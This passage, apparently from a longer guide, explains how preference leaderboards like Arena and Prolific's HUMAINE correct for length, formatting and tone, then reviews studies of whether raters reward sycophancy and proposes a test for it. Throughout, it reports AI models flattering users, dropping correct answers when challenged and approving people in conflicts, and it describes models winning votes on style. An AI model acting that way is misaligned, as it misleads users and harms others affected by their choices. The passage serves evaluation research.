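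They suggest that MT-bench held up better because it uses expert raters and 80 questions written to separate the models. That may be right, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap at the top is more likely among six than among dozens. Their check can process 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. Anyone about to announce a winner could run it, read the votes it picks out, and call the result a tie if it picks out only a few.

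### Changes that every model shares

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score doesn't change its predictions. A leaderboard therefore has to fix one model's score at a chosen value to determine the rest. Chatbot Arena set an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points, and Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000.

If every model became equally more flattering, their scores and ranking wouldn't change. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.405 in log-odds, or 70 points, and opening an answer with a compliment adds 0.3 to a model's log-odds. If only A does this, its lead grows to 0.705, or 122 points. If B starts doing it too, the two effects cancel and A's lead returns to 70 points, although users now get more flattery.

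Keeping an old, unchanged model in the comparisons helps a little. Newer models will outscore it if they flatter more and voters like the flattery, but they will also outscore it if they are simply better, and the scores don't show which happened. An evaluator who wants to know whether models are becoming more flattering or longer-winded has to measure that in the answers themselves.

### Adding style to the formula

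When only some models are wordy or heavily formatted, the votes do contain information about how much this helps them. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group where Arena began, introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added features of the answers to the formula alongside the models' strengths. With length alone, the log-odds that A wins become:

*a* − *b* + *c* × (how much longer A's answer is)

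The software estimates *c* and the strengths together from the votes. The other features were the numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases.

Arena measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, and uses a relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The relative difference in length between two answers is the difference in tokens divided by their total. It is 300/900, or 0.33, for answers of 600 and 300 tokens, and the same for answers of 40 and 20. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, it is only 0.02. This makes sense because 20 extra tokens double the length of a 20-token answer but are hard to notice in one of 500. The software then divides the relative difference by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies from vote to vote.

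In April 2025 Arena's published coefficient for length was 0.2381. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI agents trained language models and people voted on the results, gives the version of the formula that Arena uses. In that formula, a style coefficient is measured in natural log-odds per standard deviation, not as a percentage or a share of wins. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore gains 0.2381 × 174, or about 41 points. If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 56% of the time.

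The coefficient was published without the standard deviation, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 0.33. The difference between a 600-token answer and a 300-token answer is then one standard deviation. If A won its 60 votes in 100 with answers always twice as long as B's, style control would take 0.238 off its lead of 0.405. The remaining lead of 0.167 equals 29 points, or an expected win rate of 54% at equal length.

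The 0.2381 coefficient couldn't have been estimated from those 100 votes alone. If A's answers are always twice as long, no one can tell from the votes whether people prefer A or prefer long answers. Arena can estimate the coefficient because it compares many models, and each model's answer is sometimes the longer of the two and sometimes the shorter. A comparison between two versions of one model often lacks this variety. In the legal documents that Yang and colleagues tested, the longer document was the better one in 99.3% of pairs.

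Even with some variety, a small number of votes gives unsteady coefficients. The *RSI Arena* study estimated its coefficients from 795 votes in one round and 1,096 in the next. The coefficient for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394, and the one for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. In the first round, the interval for length included zero, although the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, and the study had too few votes to reliably separate the effects of these features.

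LMSYS had far more data and found that length was the dominant feature. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was connected with length. With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

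### Tone

Arena's researchers later extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Google model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers think this is because some users ask for them, with prompts such as "Roast me".

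When the formula controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. These changes are relative to a ranking with no style control, so some of the movement comes from controlling for length and formatting.

A cheerful tone may not explain much of the 64% either. That figure is a raw count that doesn't adjust for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long they were, and stronger or wordier models may have been more cheerful. In the regression, which adjusts for both, very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and neutral tone −0.0258. The researchers don't explain the units of the tone coefficients, but these are small next to the 0.2381 for length. Emoji had almost no effect.

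### Evidence from other sites

While people chat with a model on Showdown, the site offers them a second answer from another model, with both names hidden. Scale AI found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The other comparisons ended in ties. Excluding those, the longer answer won roughly three times in four.

A difference of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 English words, so these are extreme cases. The figures are also raw, like the 64% for tone, and the models that write such long answers may be better models. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 5th to 10th place and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. Scale AI also controlled for loading time and found, unexpectedly, that people preferred slower answers. It suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but admits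 that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

The French data show different voter preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models, using one formula with 13 features. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. Bold text added 11.0% to the odds. Varied vocabulary, measured by how few words an answer repeats within any stretch of 50, added 16.8%. These figures aren't comparable with Arena's because the researchers used the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference.

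The estimate for bold text also depended on what else was in the formula. Bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds when considered by itself, 19.0% when the researchers added other kinds of formatting, and 11.0% when they also added length and language. To interpret a claim such as "bold text raises the odds by 27%", an evaluator needs to know what the formula held equal.

Longer answers don't win everywhere, and in Prolific's HUMAINE study they had no advantage.

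### What Arena controls for now

Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, and it still uses the four features that LMSYS chose in 2024, according to the *RSI Arena* study. The main exception is the ranking for models that search the web. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena noticed style had different effects in that ranking and went back to the formula without style control.

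In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes it collects during ordinary chats. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both advantages and removes them from the scores for text, image understanding, search and documents.

Arena's default score apparently doesn't correct for tone, so a model keeps the votes it wins by being cheerful. Chen and colleagues said they would soon add sentiment control to every category. Arena promises in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* to record every change in method since July 2025 in its changelog, but the changelog had no entry for this change by late October 2026.

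Evaluators can apply the same methods to their own votes with *Arena-Rank*, a free package from LMArena containing the code behind the site's rankings, including style control and confidence intervals.

### When length is part of the quality

Style control estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. This is appropriate if the extra length is padding, but an answer can also be longer because it includes a step that the other one left out. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so it credits the advantage to length rather than to the model in both. LMSYS acknowledged this from the start, giving the example that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

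A length correction based on the within-question results in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) would have penalised answers for being complete. Six LLM judges marked answers against a list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74, but they also covered more of the criteria. Three of the six sets of answers were more than twice as long as the others and scored no better on average, at 0.868 compared with 0.875 for the shorter sets. People voting on a website may behave differently from LLM judges with a checklist.

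In other cases, the extra length doesn't seem to improve the content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer without being better on the criteria that matter most for safety.

In the *RSI Arena* study, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retrained its model after seeing users' votes, and the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. With style control on, its score rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. The new answers may well have been much more useful, since 61 tokens is about 45 words, which is too short for many questions. But style control may also have corrected too little for such a large change in length. In the study's first round, the reference model led the best agent-trained model by 21 points without style control and by one point with it, so whether the agent had caught up with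 NVIDIA, which made the reference model, depends on which figure one accepts.

If style control only removed bias, the corrected rankings should agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with outside benchmarks and didn't find better agreement, although the full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes an answer good, so this doesn't prove that the correction fails, but it does mean that nobody should present the corrected ranking as the true one.

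The advice to publish the raw and style-adjusted rankings side by side is good. If a model leads in both, the measured style features are unlikely to explain its lead. If it leads only in the raw ranking, someone should read its answers to find out what any extra length contains.

### Pairs that differ in one property

An evaluator can make two versions of an answer that differ only in length and ask people to choose between them, instead of correcting for length afterwards. In the bread example, one version would give the correct 425 °F plainly, and the other would add a compliment on the loaf. If people choose the second version more than half the time, they like the compliment.

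Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of answers to isolate five properties: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one property, for instance by telling it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. They then had it rewrite the result to remove that property, and compared the two rewrites. If they had used the original answer instead, only one of the pair would have been rewritten by a model, and rewriting may leave traces of its own.

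For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the properties. For vagueness, where the questions were about language research, the researchers judged the pairs themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what they were testing. Four reward models and three LLM judges then evaluated the same pairs.

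People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. People were evenly split on flattery and reward models were close to that, but LLM judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. LLM judges also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness.

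The result for length seems to contradict the votes on Arena and Showdown, where longer answers win. One explanation is that people like longer answers when the extra words add substance and dislike them when the text is only padded. In that case, much of Arena's length coefficient would reflect substance, and style control would be removing credit for it. But the participants, unlike Arena's visitors, also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully.

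Some edits also changed more than length. In one published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer, more pompous one about "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", with an added recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. A rater who rejects the new sentence may be objecting to its pomposity rather than its length.

People also disagreed a lot. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, but they count a two-to-one split as 67%, so that is the lowest possible score. Their figure means that 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. The majority chose the longer version in 30 of those 89 pairs, and with so few pairs the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. That whole range is below half, so it is reasonably safe to conclude that people chose the longer version less often than the shorter one, though the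 exact share is uncertain.

The gap between people and reward models may start in the training data. In a sample of the preference ratings used for training, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary pairs may come with real expertise, and a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. To counter this, the researchers added padding, jargon or vagueness to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward models to score these below the preferred answers. After training on all three kinds, the reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the version with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%. Their results on a general test of reward models changed little.

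Edited pairs show how much a property affects ratings, but they can't replace a leaderboard because they don't show which model is better. They are most useful for checking a correction. An evaluator who plans to control for length could first pad a hundred of a model's answers, have someone confirm that the facts are unchanged, and show raters each original beside its padded version, with the sides assigned at random. If raters don't prefer the padded versions, the evaluator has little reason to penalize longer answers.

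## Testing whether raters reward flattery and agreement

Edited pairs can also test for flattery, but an evaluator first has to decide what counts as flattery. Suppose a baker asks whether 425 °F is right for a recipe that calls for 220 °C. A reply that says yes is both agreeable and correct. An evaluator who only counts how often raters prefer the more agreeable reply will also count raters who chose it because it was correct.

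In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judge the user's claim before they judge the reply. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses what users say about the world or themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or challenged what they said.

Each claim gets one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid. "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, because nobody has disproved it but the evidence is thin. "Remote work is more productive" is contested, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The reply then gets a score from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, an explicit endorsement. Failing to challenge a claim that needs it counts as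 inappropriate agreement. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

One message can contain both kinds of claim. In one of the study's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting from several fake accounts. The anger is justified, and so is warning other tenants, but the fake accounts aren't. A good reply sympathises with the tenant but objects to the fake accounts, so asking raters only whether a reply is supportive doesn't show whether it is sycophantic.

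Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to label the replies. Its labels matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 replies. In all 24 disagreements, the model had flagged a reply that the majority thought was fine, so it overcounts somewhat. Three different models agreed much less about which of two replies was more validating, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge for this should check a sample by hand.

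### Warmth without agreement

A reply can be warm without agreeing. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, treat the tone of a reply and its verdict as two separate properties. These are four possible replies to the baker who asked about 400 °F:

| | Correct | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I can see why you'd think 400, and you're close. 220 °C is 428 °F, so try 425." | "Congratulations on your first loaf! 400 is just right." |
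| **Plain** | "No, set it to 425." | "Yes, 400." |

To test the effect of tone alone, Isley and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the top commenter said yes, and had a language model rewrite the comment to acknowledge the poster's side and look for common ground. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites. Even so, common automated measures of "social sycophancy", which are based on features such as validation and positivity, scored the rewrites as much more sycophantic than the originals.

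Two hundred participants then compared original replies with warmer versions that gave the same verdict at about the same length. On a seven-point scale, they rated the warmer versions 1.50 points higher when the original was a human comment, but only 0.13 points higher when a model had written it. Reddit comments can be harsh or contain little beyond the verdict, while models are usually polite already, so 0.13 is probably the better guide for comparing two models. The same general pattern held among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster's case doesn't seem to explain it.

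*ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced several automated measures of sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. People who simply like tact would produce the same result, so it doesn't by itself show that raters reward sycophancy.

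### The original evidence that raters reward agreement

The view that preference ratings favour sycophancy comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that five AI assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when users questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in that training.

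"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A formula using these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. The belief-matching feature included agreement with correct beliefs as well as incorrect ones. The formula controlled for truthfulness, but only as judged by GPT-4.

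In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the explained correction and the persuasive agreement. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard.

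These crowdworkers weren't the people who held the misconception, so the experiment tested whether bystanders can recognise a persuasive falsehood. It couldn't show whether people enjoy being told they are right.

The researchers also scored the replies with the reward model behind Claude 2. It gave the persuasive agreement a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation. Comparing a detailed flattering answer with a one-line correction therefore partly measures a preference for detail.

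Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably one of several causes of sycophancy, because models showed some sycophancy before preference training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that later researchers often repeated the claim about preferences without testing it. They used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. The preference stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

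This result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to agreement. Developers can use choices by AI judges as well as by people in the preference stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human votes. And if raters do like agreement, they will still vote for a model that learned to agree elsewhere.

### When the higher-rated answer leads to a worse outcome

The strongest evidence that people reward agreement comes from experiments in which the replies agree with the participants themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the same Reddit forum, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved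 of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers assigned the approving and disapproving versions at random.

The table shows how much approval changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
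|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted the model 6–9% more, but their willingness to apologise or otherwise put things right fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

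This is the clearest case of people giving a higher rating to an answer that leaves them worse off. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the difference can't be explained by some participants being more likely to seek out flattery. The same participants supplied both the ratings and the outcomes, and the approving replies got higher ratings but led to worse outcomes. A preference vote would record only that participants liked the approving reply better. It wouldn't include the view of the person they had fallen out with, who bears much of the harm.

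Participants also often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair", so asking them whether the reply was biased wouldn't have revealed the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. The reply's approval affected participants' willingness to repair the conflict and their belief that they were right, while changing its tone from neutral to warm and human-like had no significant effect on either.

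One reason for caution about the outcomes is that nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts. Someone who was treated badly and becomes less willing to apologise may have received good advice. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had at least agreed that the poster was wrong.

Second, Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approving. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies that persuaded people to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the same researchers, did use a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who talked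 to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that flattery may do less harm than the comparison with disapproval implies.

That matters a great deal for deciding whether flattery harms people, but less for deciding whether to trust the ratings, because the reply that led more people to apologise still got lower ratings.

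Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly about their own situation with three unlabelled models, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. The affirming model got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They preferred it for how the conversation felt, and seem to have been aware of this.

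In a separate three-week experiment, participants who used the affirming model found their conversations more helpful than participants who used the neutral one. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The prompts steered participants towards questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm.

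### Votes from ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how often agreement decides a vote in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this effect in three large collections of preference ratings. One contains votes from Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. Another, HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, contains choices by crowdworkers who were asked to choose as if the request were theirs. Meta and others collected the third, Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries to study how values differ.

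For each pair, the researchers checked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, equally agreeable or less so:

| | More | Equal | Less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margin is the first column minus the third. On Arena, that is 28.4 − 19.8 = 8.6 points. If agreement made no difference, directly or indirectly, the margin would be about zero. The two answers were equally agreeable in 51.8% of votes. In the other 48.2%, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time (28.4/48.2).

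That looks like a moderate taste for agreement, but it includes agreement with claims that were correct. These are the margins for some kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
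| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF well, but not Arena. When Arena's visitors made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a margin of 23.4 points, higher than for either kind of valid claim in the table. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

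The 23.4 figure is rough because the paper reports only that each of these cells contains more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. It would be just as risky to treat Community Alignment as proof that careful annotators resist flattery, because its American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points.

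Users' openness to criticism also mattered, and some people who ask for honest criticism seem to reward it. Arena's margin was 21.8 points when a user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement but was right, compared with −3.5 points when a user invited criticism and was wrong.

Across all kinds of claim, the preferred answer on Arena was only 2.0 percentage points more likely than the rejected one to contain inappropriate agreement, and 4.1 points less likely to contain inappropriate pushback. So Arena's voters punish models for wrongly correcting them about twice as strongly as they reward models for wrongly agreeing. A developer who tries to remove sycophancy by making a model more argumentative could easily, and justifiably, lose votes.

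The analysis has two weaknesses that could bias its result in opposite directions. The graders often disagreed about which answer was more agreeable, and random grading errors tend to shrink a margin towards zero. But the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the study doesn't account for how good each model is. If the better models are also more agreeable, the votes they win for other reasons will make agreement look more popular than it is.

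### Prolific's HUMAINE study

Prolific's June 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, accounts for the strength of each model. Members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, then pick an overall winner. The report covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

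Prolific had LLM judges score the conversations for features such as sycophancy and substance, which it defines as how far the answer achieved the user's goal. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer's advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation:

| | All votes together | With model strength held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
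| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

An odds ratio of 1.33 would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%, and a ratio of 1.12 would raise it to 53%. Accounting for which models were competing reduces the apparent reward for sycophancy by about 60%, from 0.285 to 0.113 on the log-odds scale. The remaining effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 1.15. Substance had more than twice the effect, and longer answers did slightly worse.

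Accounting for model strength lowers the odds ratio for flattery from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that models that win more often also tend to score higher for sycophancy, at least as the LLM judges measure it. Prolific says that the 60% comes from weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That can't be right as stated, because if the flattering models usually lost, flattery would look less successful than it is, and accounting for strength would raise its odds ratio. Either way, 1.12 is the better estimate of what flattery itself adds.

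Prolific's main finding is that wins for substance outnumber wins for surface by 2.49 to 1. It counts a win for substance when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a win for surface when a less effective answer wins while being longer or more flattering. Most votes seem to fit neither definition. According to Prolific, surface decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and wins for substance were about 10 percentage points more common, so the two together would make up less than a quarter of votes. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about 6 points. Prolific thinks this is because models are now closer in substance, so flattery and length more often break a tie.

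Prolific also rebuilt its ranking after removing the effects of length, flattery and unsupported confidence from the scores. The new ranking correlated 0.99 with the original. The top four models kept their places, though one model fell from fifth to tenth. Flattery can therefore help an individual answer without changing the ranking much.

### Why prediction stopped at 66%

Prolific tried to predict each vote from the conversation but reached at most about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It tried length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores as predictors, and also had an LLM judge read both conversations and pick the winner. Including the rater's own past explanations changed accuracy by about a point. Prolific also used a model to suggest features that might explain people's choices, based on the choices themselves. When it scored those features without showing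 the judge who had won, predictions got 1.4 points worse, so the convincing explanations had been rationalisations.

Raters' choices were easiest to predict when one answer was clearly better. On close pairs, the choice depended on something the features missed. This could be a real quality, such as how well the answer fitted the person's circumstances, a subtler kind of flattery, or inconsistency in the raters' choices. Prolific can't tell these apart because it hasn't asked the same people to repeat their comparisons.

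A single underlying factor, the rater's general impression, explained 65% of the variation across the four separate ratings and the overall choice. People who liked a model overall tended to rate it higher on everything, much as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. If flattery improves the general impression, it will probably raise the score for task performance too, so asking about task performance separately isn't a reliable way to filter out flattery. The match between this 65% and the 66% rate of correct guesses may well be a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things and have no reason to be equal, although Prolific suggests it probably isn't.

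The separate ratings carry some extra information. In about 17% of votes, at least one rating went against the overall choice, as when someone preferred a model they trusted less. These people rated their likelihood of using the winner again at an average of 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when nearly all the ratings favoured the winner. People who once voted in a particular pattern were 2.7 times as likely to repeat it as chance would predict, while age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. Small national differences still add up over thousands of votes, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

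HUMAINE is the best evidence so far that ordinary raters mostly reward substance, but it relies on LLM judges to assess substance, and these judges may miss the same errors that raters miss. If so, raters who prefer a confident but wrong answer about a medicine could be counted as rewarding substance. Prolific also didn't label each claim as valid or invalid when measuring sycophancy, so its measure can't distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Prolific sells access to raters, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that the public judges answers well, though it did publish the sycophancy result, which reflects less well on its raters.

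### Why the studies reach different results

Extra flattery can lower ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about things such as investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. Some had no chatbot, some had an ordinary one, and some had one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be chance.

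The ordinary chatbot agreed with people but also told them useful things. It brought those with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them further in the direction they already leaned. It also made answers more accurate where there was a correct one.

These results are easier to reconcile when the comparisons are side by side:

| Study | How the answers differed | Who rated them | Effect of more agreement |
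|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval or disapproval | People in a real or imagined conflict | Quality ratings 9–15% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging | People discussing their own situation | 54.6% chose the affirming model |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Agreement or correction | Bystanders | Most preferred the correction |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Arena | As two models happened to differ | People with their own questions | Margin of 8.6 points |
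| Prolific | As two models happened to differ | People with their own topics | Odds ratio of 1.12 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra sycophancy | People making a decision | Ratings slightly lower |

Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from how far apart the answers were. Cheng and colleagues offered people either approval or disapproval. Two ordinary models rarely differ that much, and on Arena just over half of the pairs were equally agreeable. If both answers agree with the user, agreement can't decide the vote, and more of it may only annoy the user. A model that started to disagree with users when its rivals didn't could still lose a lot of votes.

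Raters' personal involvement probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker. People favored agreement most when they were discussing their own conflicts and situations, and Arena's largest margin in the table of claims was for mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Bystanders in the misconception experiment mostly preferred to see the user corrected, but that experiment was about facts, and people may care less about being right about those. In Cheng and colleagues' results, approval raised quality ratings more in imagined conflicts than in real ones, the opposite of what we would expect if personal involvement mattered. However, the real conflicts involved a live conversation instead of a single reply, which could also explain the difference. Settling the question would require showing the same pairs of answers to both the people involved and bystanders.

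### A test an evaluator can run

An evaluator can include that comparison in a fairly small test. The test is worth running before a release, since OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic.

The test needs claims that raters believe and that the evaluator knows to be right or wrong. The evaluator can collect these by giving raters a short quiz on the subject the model will be used for, such as oven temperatures. For each of a rater's answers, the evaluator prepares one reply that agrees and one that disagrees, with the same warmth, length and amount of explanation. Someone else should check that only the verdict differs. The rater then picks one of the two replies, which are shown side by side in random order.

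Suppose that 200 raters who got their question right and 200 who got it wrong each vote once:

| | Rater was right | Rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the reply that agreed | 90% | 35% |

Agreement wins 62.5% of all votes, mostly because raters recognise a correct answer. If the evaluator hadn't checked the claims, this would look like a strong preference for flattery. The 35% figure is more important, and it has a margin of error of about 7 points.

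Even the 35% may not reflect a preference for flattery, because raters who believe that 400 is correct will think the reply saying so is accurate. To find out, the evaluator can show the correct conversion to another 200 raters who got the question wrong, just before they vote. If their figure falls to 5%, the first group mostly chose the wrong reply because they didn't know the answer. If it stays near 30%, people want agreement even when they know it's wrong. The evaluator can also show the conversion to people who never took the quiz and have them judge the same pairs. Comparing the two informed groups shows how much the preference depends on having made the mistake oneself.

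A second set of pairs should keep the verdict the same and vary only the warmth. If raters prefer a warm correction to a plain one, the evaluator has no reason to penalise warmth. It also helps to ask raters after the vote what temperature they would now set. If someone prefers the flattering reply but still chooses 425, they enjoyed the compliment without being misled, whereas choosing 400 would underbake the bread. Everyone should get the correct answers at the end.

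Questions about people's own conduct have no answer key. For these, the evaluator can have people write to the other person in the conflict, as Cheng and colleagues did, and add a neutral reply, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Independent readers who have seen both sides of the conflict could then judge the messages.

To test a real model, the evaluator can give the old and new versions the same right and wrong user claims, record how often each version agrees, and have people vote on the answers. Suppose the new version wins 52% of votes where the user was right and 64% where the user was wrong. If it also agrees with more of the wrong claims than the old version does, part of its lead probably comes from telling users they are right when they are wrong.

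## Judging fiction and poetry

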